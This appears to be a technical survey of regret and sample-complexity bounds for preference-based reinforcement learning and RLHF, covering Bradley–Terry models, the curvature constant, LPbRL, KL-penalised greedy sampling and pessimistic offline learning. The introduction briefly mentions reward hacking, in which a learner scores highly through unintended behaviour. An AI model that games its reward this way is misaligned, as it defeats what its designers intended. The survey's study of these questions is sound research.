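# Regret and sample-complexity bounds for reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences

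## Learning from comparisons, and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead looks at two examples of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner has to work out how to act from many such choices. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training chatbots. Theorists study how many comparisons a learner needs before it acts nearly as well as possible, and what makes that number large. Two papers are central to this work. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies a learner that chooses what the person will compare. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu,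 Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a learner that can use only comparisons that have already been collected.

A comparison yields only a single bit, but designers use comparisons because they often cannot write down a numerical reward. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) point to driving and robotics, where users struggle both to specify a reward and to demonstrate the behaviour they want. A slightly wrong reward can also be harmful, because the learner may score highly through behaviour nobody intended ("reward hacking"). Comparisons are easier to get right. Few people can rate the taste of a dish on an absolute scale, but as Yue, Broder and colleagues observe in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, they can reliably say that one dish tastes better than another.

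### The setting

The usual model is an episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner sees a state, picks an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The sequence of states and actions in an episode, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is called a trajectory. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each situation. Since the transitions are random, one policy can produce different trajectories.

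In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner would now see a reward. Here it sees only which of two trajectories the judge preferred. Theorists still assume that every trajectory has a score, which the learner never observes, and that the judge's answers depend on it. To keep the number of unknowns manageable, they describe each trajectory by a feature vector φ(τ), a list of d numbers that the learner can compute, and take the score to be a weighted sum of those numbers:

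r(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w⋆⟩

The learner has to find the weights w⋆. For a delivery robot, the features might be the minutes taken and the number of bumps into furniture, and w⋆ would measure how much the judge minds each. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average score of the trajectories it produces.

How strong this assumption is depends on the features. Novoseller and colleagues count how often a trajectory visits each state-action pair. With S states and A actions, this gives d = SA features, and the score is a sum of per-step rewards. Pacchiano and colleagues also allow features of the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot entered the same room twice. The best action may then depend on everything earlier in the episode, so they have to compare their learner with the best policy that can use this history, and the number of such policies is enormous.

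### From scores to preferences

Judges are inconsistent, so the model has to turn scores into probabilities. Most of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. A function that turns a score difference into a preference probability is called a link function. If the two scores are 1 and 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the judge picks the higher-scoring trajectory about 73% of the time.

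Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 0.73, because adding a constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes this point about the reward models behind chatbots. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the scores, however much data is collected. This does not affect the choice of policy, since the constant shifts the scores of all policies equally, but it complicates algorithms. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, note that standard methods such as Q-learning rely on estimates of absolute future reward, which comparisons cannot supply. Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

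The learner benefits from the judge's inconsistency. In an example from Xu and colleagues, policy A scores 1 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, while policy B always scores 0.01. A is much better on average (0.1 against 0.01), but a judge who never makes a mistake prefers B's trajectory nine times out of ten, because the judge reports only which score is higher, not by how much. If the judge instead follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 52% of the time, because the judge is close to indifferent between 0 and 0.01 but clearly favours 1 over 0.01. Xu and colleagues also proved that with error-free judges, three policies can beat one another in a circle, which leaves no overall winner.

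Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) concluded in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link function is a sharp step or if the learner does not know the link function. The theory therefore requires judges to err in a way the designer knows in advance, which is a lot to assume about people. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry form as a useful approximation that often works well, and claims for it should not go much further than that.

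Sometimes a judge ranks K items at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all K, then the best of those left, and so on. With the items numbered in the order in which the judge placed them, and scores r₁ to r_K, the probability of the ranking is

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = ∏ₖ e^(rₖ) / (e^(rₖ) + … + e^(r_K)), where k runs from 1 to K

Three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0 are ranked from highest to lowest score with probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. For K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

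### Fitting the scores, and the curvature constant

To estimate the weights, the learner asks which w would have made the judge's actual answers most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE. Write xᵢ for the features of the winner of comparison i minus the features of the loser. The MLE then minimises

L(w) = − Σᵢ log σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩)

Fitting w this way is logistic regression, with feature differences as the inputs and no intercept. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and Pacchiano and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of w to make the solution unique. Developers train chatbot reward models on the same loss, with a neural network's score in place of the weighted sum. Zhu and colleagues connect the two by taking φ from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, so fitting w amounts to training a new last layer. They acknowledge that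 training OpenAI's InstructGPT, their running example, could also adjust the inner layers.

How much the learner gains from one more comparison depends partly on the feature difference xᵢ. If both of the robot's runs took the same time, the judge's answer carries no information about how much the judge minds delay. Coverage is how well a dataset's feature differences span the directions that matter, and it becomes decisive when the learner cannot choose its data.

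The gain also depends on the link function's slope at the score gap z. For the logistic function, this slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and its reciprocal is 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

| Score gap z | Chance that the judge prefers the better item | One over the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 |

The curvature constant is the largest value the last column can take in a given problem. Pacchiano and colleagues call it κ, and Zhu and colleagues write it as 1/γ. The column's value is 4 when the two scores are equal, and the constant grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible score gap.

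The reason is that a judge who compares something excellent with something dreadful almost always prefers the excellent one, whether the gap is 5 or 6. The preference probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.998, and detecting that change would take on the order of a thousand comparisons. Between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 it rises from 0.50 to 0.73, which a few dozen comparisons would be enough to detect. κ is a worst-case value, fixed by the limits on the size of the features and weights even if the most lopsided comparison they permit never comes up. Whether a wide range of scores really requires as much data as κ suggests is a separate question, and it bears directly on how reliable RLHF is.

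### Two ways of keeping score

Suppose the learner runs for T episodes. In the set-up of *Dueling RL* it picks two policies in each episode, runs both, and receives one bit saying which trajectory the judge preferred. Its regret is the total shortfall against the best policy π⋆, with the two policies averaged:

R_T = Σₜ [ J(π⋆) − ½(J(πₜ¹) + J(πₜ²)) ], where t runs from 1 to T

Every episode counts toward regret, including the poor early ones. This creates a tension specific to learning from comparisons, because running the best-looking policy against itself should add the least regret but yields little information. Novoseller and colleagues note that both trajectories count toward regret, while the learner learns only from the difference between them. They found that, for this reason, standard proofs for learners with numerical rewards did not carry over.

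Regret never falls, so a good result is one in which it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. The typical bound is C√T, where C depends on the problem. Dividing by T gives a bound of C/√T on the average gap per episode. With C = 50, this bound is 0.5 after 10,000 episodes and 0.05 after a million. Whatever the value of C, making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes, a relationship that appears throughout the subject.

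Sub-optimality is the other measure. Here the learner hands over one policy π̂ at the end of training, and only that policy counts:

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π⋆) − J(π̂)

Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to bring this gap below a chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Xu and colleagues count environment steps and comparisons separately, because a human judgement usually costs far more than a simulated step. If the gap shrinks like C/√n with n comparisons, then reaching ε takes C²/ε² comparisons, so making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

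A learner with low regret can also produce a good final policy by picking one of its past policies uniformly at random. The expected gap in value between that policy and an optimal one equals the learner's average regret per episode. The converse does not hold, because a learner with an excellent final policy may have performed very badly during training. That is acceptable in a simulator but would not be in a clinical trial, where each episode is a patient's treatment.

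### From dueling bandits to reinforcement learning

The idea of charging a learner for what it compares came from web search. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine to improve itself from clicks. A click is a poor absolute measure, since people click on whatever is at the top. But an engine can interleave the results of two ranking methods on one page and see which method's results attract the clicks. Yue and Joachims defined regret as the share of users who would have preferred the best method to the ones the engine used, and proved a bound that grows as T^(3/4). (Pacchiano and colleagues later showed that regret in preference probabilities and regret in scores agree up to constant factors, provided features and weights are small.)

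A dueling bandit has no states. The learner picks two options and is told which one won. Full reinforcement learning is harder because the learner chooses policies but the judge sees trajectories, and the same policy can produce different trajectories by chance. Novoseller and colleagues gave the first regret guarantee for this case. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how the environment works and what the judge values. In each round it draws two guesses from that distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and updates the distribution based on the judge's answer. As evidence builds up, the two guesses become more alike, so exploration decreases automatically. They proved that regret grows at a rate of S√(2AT log A), where T counts single time steps.

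That result assumes that preference probability rises linearly with the score gap. It is also asymptotic, so it gives the rate the algorithm eventually reaches but not how long it takes to get there. The justification given is that the learner observes the transitions directly and should learn them much faster than the rewards. Xu and colleagues objected that reaching that rate could take time exponential in the episode length H.

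Their own algorithm has finite-time guarantees. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state, it sets an artificial reward for getting there, so that an ordinary reinforcement-learning method can learn to reach it. It then compares the available actions in pairs, following each action with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. One version needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, while no method can do better than about SA/ε². The number of steps this version needs grows as 1/ε³. A second version reduces that growth to 1/ε² but generally uses more comparisons, so a designer can choose whether to save the judge's time or the machine's.

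Both guarantees are for problems small enough to list every state. One bounds regret only in the long run, and the other bounds the amount of data needed to learn a single final policy. Pacchiano and colleagues combined linear scores with finite-time regret bounds in an algorithm called LPbRL.

### Language models as the one-step case

RLHF for a chatbot's single exchange with a user is the simplest case of this setting. The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode then ends, so H = 1. A trajectory is a prompt with its response, and there are no transitions to learn. Problems in which the learner sees a context, acts once, and has no influence on the next context are called contextual bandits.

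Sub-optimality becomes the gap between the best response's score and the score of the policy's response, averaged over prompts. When judges only compare responses to the same prompt, any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the difference between the two scores. These comparisons therefore give a reward model no firm basis for scoring a good response to one prompt above a good response to another.

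Lambert treats the one-step model as the usual case but notes that developers can also model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode. The chatbot's reply then affects what the user writes next, and the bounds again depend on both H and the transitions. Zhu and colleagues extend their results to this setting.

In an offline pipeline, existing models generate the responses, labellers rank them, and only then is a policy trained on the fitted reward. The learner cannot select the most informative comparisons, and its performance measure does not include the quality of the responses in the dataset. The natural measure is therefore the sub-optimality of the final policy. Regret suits a system that learns from people while serving them, because it also counts the shortfall in the responses they receive during learning.

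## Regret when the learner chooses the comparisons

A learner that chooses its own comparisons has to balance keeping regret low against getting informative answers. LPbRL, the algorithm Pacchiano and colleagues designed for this problem, discards every policy that is clearly worse than another and then experiments freely with the rest.

### How LPbRL works

Assume for now that the learner knows the transition probabilities and lacks only the judge's weights, w⋆. It can then calculate φ(π), the average feature vector of the trajectories that a policy π produces, and the policy's value is ⟨φ(π), w⋆⟩. In each episode the learner does the following:

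1. It fits the weights to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood. If the estimate is larger than w⋆ could be, the learner moves it back inside the permitted range.
2. It builds a confidence set around the estimate, a region that contains w⋆ with high probability.
3. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. A policy stays in the pool unless some rival's estimated lead over it exceeds the margin of error for that pair.
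4. From the pool, it picks the two policies whose expected features differ most in uncertain directions.
5. It runs both policies, observes which trajectory the judge prefers, and adds the answer to its data.

"Uncertain directions" has an exact meaning. Let x be the difference φ(π) − φ(π′). Let V be the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over the pairs of policies from earlier episodes, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a pair is

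u(π, π′) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

and the margin of error in step 3 is γ·u(π, π′), where the multiplier γ grows roughly as κ√d. Suppose the delivery robot's earlier pairs of policies differed by one minute in 100 episodes and by one bump in 4. Leaving out the identity term, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. Two policies one minute apart then have an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, and two policies one bump apart have 1/√4 = 0.5, so the learner would rather compare policies that differ in bumps. As answers accumulate, the margins narrow and the pool shrinks, and both policies in each episode come closer to the best one.

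V is built from the expected features of policies, but the judge sees individual trajectories. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the matrix of expected features stays close enough to the matrix of observed features for the method to work with a somewhat larger γ.

### The regret bounds

Theorem 1 covers known transitions. With high probability,

R_T ≤ (4κβ + 2α) · √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd)))

Here B is the maximum length of a feature vector, β is the width of the confidence set, and α is the allowance for the gap between trajectories and policies. Ignoring logarithmic factors, β and α both grow as √d, so the bound is of order κd√T if the limits on features and weights are constants. The bound does not depend on the number of states, and it depends on the episode length H only through B, which can grow in proportion to H when features add up over steps. No method can achieve regret of lower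 order than d√T for linear bandits, the simpler problem with numerical rewards and no states, so the dependence on d and T is close to the best possible.

The proof first shows that the best policy, π⋆, never leaves the pool. Its true lead over any rival is at least zero, and the estimated lead differs from the true one by at most the margin of error, so no rival's estimated lead over π⋆ can exceed that margin. The learner runs two policies from the pool, π₁ and π₂. Because π₁ is still in the pool, the estimated lead of π⋆ over it is at most γ·u(π⋆, π₁). The estimate may be off by the same amount, so the true shortfall of π₁ is at most 2γ·u(π⋆, π₁). Both π⋆ and π₁ are in the pool, and the learner picked the most uncertain pair, (π₁, π₂), so u(π⋆, π₁) ≤ u(π₁, π₂). The same argument applies to π₂, so the regret of the episode is at most 2γ·u(π₁, π₂).

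The last step is to add up the uncertainties. Each comparison in an uncertain direction enlarges V in that direction, so the next comparison in that direction is less uncertain. In d dimensions, the squared uncertainties sum to no more than about 2d log T over the whole run. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the uncertainties sum to at most about √(2dT log T), and multiplying by γ gives κd√T.

The guarantee in Pacchiano and colleagues' Theorem 1 scales with κ, but their remark after the theorem gives only √κ. The theorem multiplies the width β by κ, and β has one part from the penalty on the weights and another, of order √d, from noise in the judge's answers. A suitable penalty reduces the first part's contribution to √κ, but the noise still contributes κ√d, which the remark omits. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also quotes the result as κd√T. When scores differ by up to 5, κ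 is about 150 and √κ about 12, so the remark makes the guarantee look about twelve times better than it is.

Theorem 1 also covers scores that depend on the whole trajectory, but the pool must then include policies whose actions can depend on the episode so far. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state and time is defined by 50 choices, one for each state and step, so there are 2⁵⁰ such policies. A deterministic policy that can use the whole history is defined by about 1.7 million choices. When the transitions are known, the larger number of policies does not worsen the bound, because the proof uses only each policy's d expected features.

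When the transitions are unknown, the number of policies matters, because the learner has to estimate φ(π) from its own experience and the estimates must be accurate for all policies at once. In the usual argument, the error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and here that logarithm is exponential in H. Pacchiano and colleagues argue that only policies that are optimal for some choice of weights matter, and that a far smaller collection approximates these well. However, one step in their appendix counts only |A|^|S| policies, the number of fixed rules that choose an action from the current state alone, and it is not obvious that this step covers policies that also use earlier states and actions.

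The version of LPbRL for unknown transitions widens the margins with a bonus for each state-action pair, which shrinks as the learner visits that pair more often. The learner then picks the two policies with the largest combined uncertainty about the judge and the environment. Theorem 2 bounds its regret, up to logarithms, by

κd√T + H^(3/2)√(|S||A|dTH) + H|S|√(|A|dTH)

With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 20 features and scores at most 1 apart, κd√T is about 100√T, while the terms for the unknown transitions are about 10,000√T and 32,000√T, so learning how the environment works accounts for nearly the whole bound. If scores can be 10 apart, κd√T rises to about 440,000√T, and learning from the judge's comparisons becomes the largest part of the bound.

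(The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives different formulas, without κ: SHd log(T/δ)√T for known transitions and (√d + H² + |S|)√(dT) + √(|S||A|TH) for unknown ones. The theorems are what the proofs address. The S in the formula for known transitions appears to be an older symbol for the limit on the weights, which the appendix also writes as S, and has nothing to do with the number of states.)

LPbRL's main weakness is that no one knows how to run it efficiently. Steps 3 and 4 search over all policies, which *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) describes as intractable even when the states are few enough to list. The uncertainty of a pair of policies is not a sum of per-step rewards, so standard planning, which works backwards from the last step, cannot optimize it.

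### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preference probabilities, so a comparison carries no more information than a numerical reward and usually less. Wang, Liu and Jin measured how much harder this makes learning by building a "preference-to-reward interface" between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm designed for numerical rewards. The interface runs a random policy once to obtain a fixed reference trajectory, τ₀, and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same value for how much better τ is than τ₀. If they do, it returns that value without asking the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface applies the inverse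 of the link function to τ's share of wins to estimate the difference in reward. A 73% share gives a difference of about 1. The interface then drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with true rewards, regardless of the curvature constant κ, provided that it tolerates small errors in the rewards. A separate bound limits the number of human queries to order κ²d²/g², where g is the error the algorithm tolerates and d is the "eluder dimension" of the class of reward functions, roughly the number of times a learner can mispredict an unknown function before identifying it. The number of queries does not grow with the number of episodes.

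For d = 10, an accuracy of 0.1 and scores at most 1 apart, the judge would have to repeat a single comparison about 26,000 times, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The proof also requires the repeated answers to be independent, but a person who sees the same pair again will mostly give the same answer.

Learning is also harder if the judge compares whole trajectories, because the underlying algorithm then has to learn from one number per episode. The same difficulty arises without comparisons when numerical rewards arrive only at the end of a trajectory. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and also obtained a sample-efficient algorithm.

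The guarantee of Wang, Liu and Jin concerns the final policy, whereas Wu and Sun wanted a polynomial-time algorithm with low regret. They assume a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities of each step are linear in known features. In each episode their learner fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood, adds random noise that is larger in poorly explored directions, and plans backwards with similarly noisy estimates of future value. The noise makes the learner explore, and ordinary planning still works because the noisy reward is a sum over steps. The learner then compares its new policy with the one from the previous episode, consulting the judge only when randomly drawn reward models give sufficiently different estimates of the score gap between the two policies' trajectories.

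Ignoring factors of H, the leading term of their regret bound is about d³√(κT), which grows more slowly with κ than LPbRL's κd√T but much faster with d. The bound also contains a term of order d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ + b²)^(3/2) that does not grow with T, where b limits the size of the weights. With d and H both equal to 10, this term exceeds 10¹⁴. Regret in their units cannot exceed 20 per episode, so the bound is vacuous until the learner has run more than ten trillion episodes. Polynomial running time is an advance on LPbRL, but these constants are far too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

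Wu and Sun prove a trade-off between regret and queries to the judge. Over T episodes, a learner can make on the order of √T queries with regret of order T^(3/4), or reduce regret to order √T with a query bound of order T. For a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, the first option gives 1,000 queries and a regret of about 32,000, while the second gives a bound of a million queries and a regret of 1,000. Wu and Sun also note that many systems draw both trajectories from the same policy. As that policy becomes more predictable, the two trajectories become nearly identical, and the learner gains little from the judge's answer. Drawing one trajectory from the current policy and the other from an older one avoids this.

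Linear rewards and transitions are a strong assumption, and several papers relax it. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) proved √T regret for general classes of preference and transition functions, with a complexity measure in place of the number of features. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study problems that a kernel describes, again with one binary label per episode. The most general result comes from Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026. They prove √T regret under general function approximation while accounting both for feedback on whole trajectories and for its comparative form. For linear MDPs their bound is

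dH√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ)

Their κ seems to be the reciprocal of the one in *Dueling RL*. Under the older definition, κ is at least 4, so max(H^(3/2), 1/κ) would always equal H^(3/2). In the older notation the factor is max(H^(3/2), κ), so the curvature constant affects the bound only when it exceeds H^(3/2). For 10-step episodes, that happens once scores can differ by about 3.4.

Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. The evidence supports this for how regret grows with T and d. Learning from comparisons is still less efficient because of κ, and a bound on the number of episodes does not show how much work the judge has to do.

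### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

Developers who train chatbots usually maximise something other than the plain reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and a response a, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy has a simple form: it gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(a|x)·exp(η·r(x, a)).

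In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly the simplest learner one could build on this formula. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and puts the estimate into the formula as if it were correct. It then samples one response from the resulting policy and another from π_ref, and asks the judge to compare them. The learner keeps no pool of surviving policies and adds no bonus for uncertainty, yet its regret grows only as log T, a rate that earlier algorithms had reached with explicit exploration.

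If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under π_ref, so the learner keeps trying every response that the reference policy would try. The penalty also makes the objective curve smoothly around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated reward adds regret of about the square of that error. After t comparisons, the error is around 1/√t and the added regret is around 1/t, which sums to about log T over T comparisons. Without the penalty, the added regret can be as large as the error itself, and the sum of 1/√t up to T is about 2√T.

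This result measures regret differently from LPbRL, so it is not an exponential improvement on it. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, that π_ref picks each half the time, and that η = 1. The best policy under the penalty picks the better response 73% of the time. A learner that plays this policy from the start has zero regret on the new measure, but it loses 0.27 of unpenalized reward per round on average. The new measure also ignores the response that the learner samples from π_ref. *Dueling RL* averages regret over both policies, so on its measure a learner that keeps sampling from a mediocre reference policy has regret that grows linearly with T.

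Large constants remain as well. The bound of Wu, Yang and colleagues includes the eluder dimension and a factor that they write as e^η. In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. For the Bradley–Terry model their bound is of order

ηe^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For general preferences, which need not come from any hidden score, the factor is ηe^(3η). They compare this with algorithms that explore optimistically, by favouring responses whose reward is uncertain. Those have regret of order ηd or √(dT), whichever is smaller, with d the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling thus has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and optimism has the better one when the penalty is weak. As the penalty fades, the √T rate returns. A small simulation with numerical rewards, three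 contexts and three actions gave the same pattern.

For chatbots, the logarithmic bound may be valid but too large to be informative. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites optimal penalty weights of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT. If rewards spanned a range of 1, η would be between 50 and 100, and e^(2η) would be at least 10⁴³.

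### When optimism picks the wrong pair

Optimism can also fail, by directing the learner to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan proved this for VPO, an algorithm that measures each response's uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline policy but draws both responses from its current policy. For example, three responses might have rewards 1, 0 and 0, with the good one as the baseline. If the learner doesn't try the good response early on, the gaps between it and the two bad ones stay uncertain. Optimism then makes the learner favour the bad responses and compare them with each other, which gives no information about either gap. With probability at least 16%, the regret is at least ½ in every round after the first until about ½·exp(η·r_max) rounds have passed, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible. For η = 50 and r_max = 1, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. LPbRL avoids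 this problem because it measures the uncertainty of the pair it is about to compare.

Li and Yan show that the obvious fix, drawing one of the two responses from the baseline, can also fail. If the baseline nearly always gives a terrible response, the judge nearly always prefers the alternative, so the learner cannot tell which of two good alternatives is better. They propose comparing responses from the two most recent policies, much as Wu and Sun do, and updating the baseline as the policy improves. With a penalty weight of 0.02, regret then grows as about T^0.505, and the bound is polynomial in all the parameters of the model. However, the proof covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts. Even without a penalty, the bound contains the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a chatbot.

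## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons: why pessimism is needed

When LPbRL's estimate of a policy is uncertain, it can run another comparison. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect more, and may have to evaluate behaviour that the data barely cover. The standard method fits a reward by maximum likelihood and picks the policy that scores highest. Zhu and colleagues proved that this method can fail when coverage is poor, however large the dataset grows. Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data.

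### What the comparisons determine

Take the one-step case, with n comparisons, feature vectors of length at most L and weights of length at most B. As before, xᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i. The matrix

Σ_D = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)

records which directions the data cover, and it defines a data-weighted length for any vector u:

‖u‖_D = √(uᵀΣ_D u) = √(average of ⟨u, xᵢ⟩² over the dataset)

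If u is the error in the fitted weights, ŵ − w⋆, then ⟨u, xᵢ⟩ is the error in the predicted score gap of comparison i. The data-weighted length of u is therefore the root-mean-square of these errors over the dataset. Error in a direction along which no compared pair differs adds nothing to this length, however large the error is.

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds this length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

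‖ŵ − w⋆‖_D ≤ f, where f = C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

and C is a universal constant. (The full version adds a small multiple of the identity to Σ_D, so that the matrix has an inverse, and a matching term under the root.) The proof compares two quantities. In every direction, the average loss curves at least γ times as much as Σ_D does, while noise in the labels tilts it at w⋆ by only about √(d/n). The minimum of the loss therefore lies within about √(d/n)/γ of the truth.

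The curvature constant here is 1/γ = 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB). The printed lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but the proof uses the correct value. Each score lies between −LB and LB, so two scores can differ by as much as 2LB. For LB = 5, the correction raises 1/γ from about 150 to about 22,000.

### One wrong label

A good fit on the dataset does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with a single prompt, four possible actions and true weights w⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

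| Action | Features | True score | Fitted score after one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons between actions 1 and 2, and one between actions 2 and 3. Action 4, the best one, never appears. Its score is still easy to learn because it depends only on the second weight, which alone determines the difference between the scores of actions 1 and 2. The first weight can be estimated only from the single comparison between actions 2 and 3.

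Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1, but the judge prefers action 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit B = 2 allows. For large n, the fitted weights approach (1.36, 0.1, −1.46), which gives the last column of the table. The greedy policy then picks action 1 and loses 1. If the second weight comes out slightly negative, it picks action 2 instead and loses 1.1. More data on actions 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake, so the expected loss approaches 0.27. The theorem states a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, although the printed proof covers only n above 500.

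Lemma 3.1 still holds. The first weight is wrong by about 2.4, but only one comparison in n depends on it, so the data-weighted error is about 2.4/√n, or 0.024 with 10,000 comparisons. A developer who tested this reward model on fresh comparisons from the same source would hardly notice the error.

### Scoring policies by their worst case

The pessimistic algorithm changes only what happens after the fit:

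1. It fits ŵ by maximum likelihood.
2. It collects every permitted w with ‖w − ŵ‖_D ≤ f. By Lemma 3.1, this confidence set contains w⋆ with high probability.
3. It gives each policy the value Ĵ(π), the minimum of ⟨φ(π) − v, w⟩ over the set. Here φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector and v is a fixed reference vector.
4. It returns the policy with the highest Ĵ.

If the limit B on the weights is ignored, the minimum has a closed form:

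Ĵ(π) = ⟨φ(π) − v, ŵ⟩ − f·c(π), with c(π) = √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (φ(π) − v))

The coverage coefficient c(π) is large when the data cover the policy π poorly. It closely resembles the uncertainty u(π, π′) in LPbRL, but LPbRL selects pairs with high uncertainty, whereas the pessimistic learner penalizes policies with high c(π).

In the four-action example with v = 0, c is about √n for actions 1 and 2, 0 for action 3, and about 1 for action 4. (The paper prints n/(n − 1) for action 4, but the formula gives the square root of that.) Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the deduction for action 4 shrinks to 0 as n grows, while the deduction for actions 1 and 2 stays the same size. With only one comparison, the first weight could still be any permitted value, including values below −1, so the worst-case scores of actions 1 and 2 are negative. The learner chooses action 3, which scores 0 with no deduction,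 until the deduction for action 4 falls below 0.1, and then switches to action 4.

Under the formula with C = 1 and the log(1/δ) term left out, that switch takes about 25 million comparisons, because γ allows for score gaps of 5.7 when the largest gap in the example is 1.1. The learner loses only 0.1 in the meantime. Zhu and colleagues also simulated this example with n from 10 to 500, repeating each size 100 times. As n grew, the weighted error of the fit shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, but the greedy policy stayed poor. A much narrower margin than the formula gives with C = 1 apparently works here.

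Theorem 3.2 states the general guarantee:

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2f·c(π⋆)

which is of order c(π⋆)·√(d/n)/γ. To prove it, write J_v(π) for the true value of π minus the constant ⟨v, w⋆⟩, and split the shortfall into three parts:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J_v(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J_v(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest Ĵ. The last bracket is at most zero because w⋆ is in the confidence set, so a policy's worst-case value cannot exceed its true value. That leaves the first bracket, which is the gap between the true value of π⋆ and its worst-case value. Both w⋆ and the worst-case weights lie within f of ŵ, so by Cauchy–Schwarz this gap is at most 2f·c(π⋆).

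A greedy learner uses the fitted value in place of Ĵ, which can make the last bracket large. In the example, action 1 has a fitted value of 1.46 but a true value of −0.9. With pessimism, the data only have to cover π⋆, rather than every policy that might look good by chance. The proof works for any comparator, so the data could instead cover another policy that the designer would be content to match.

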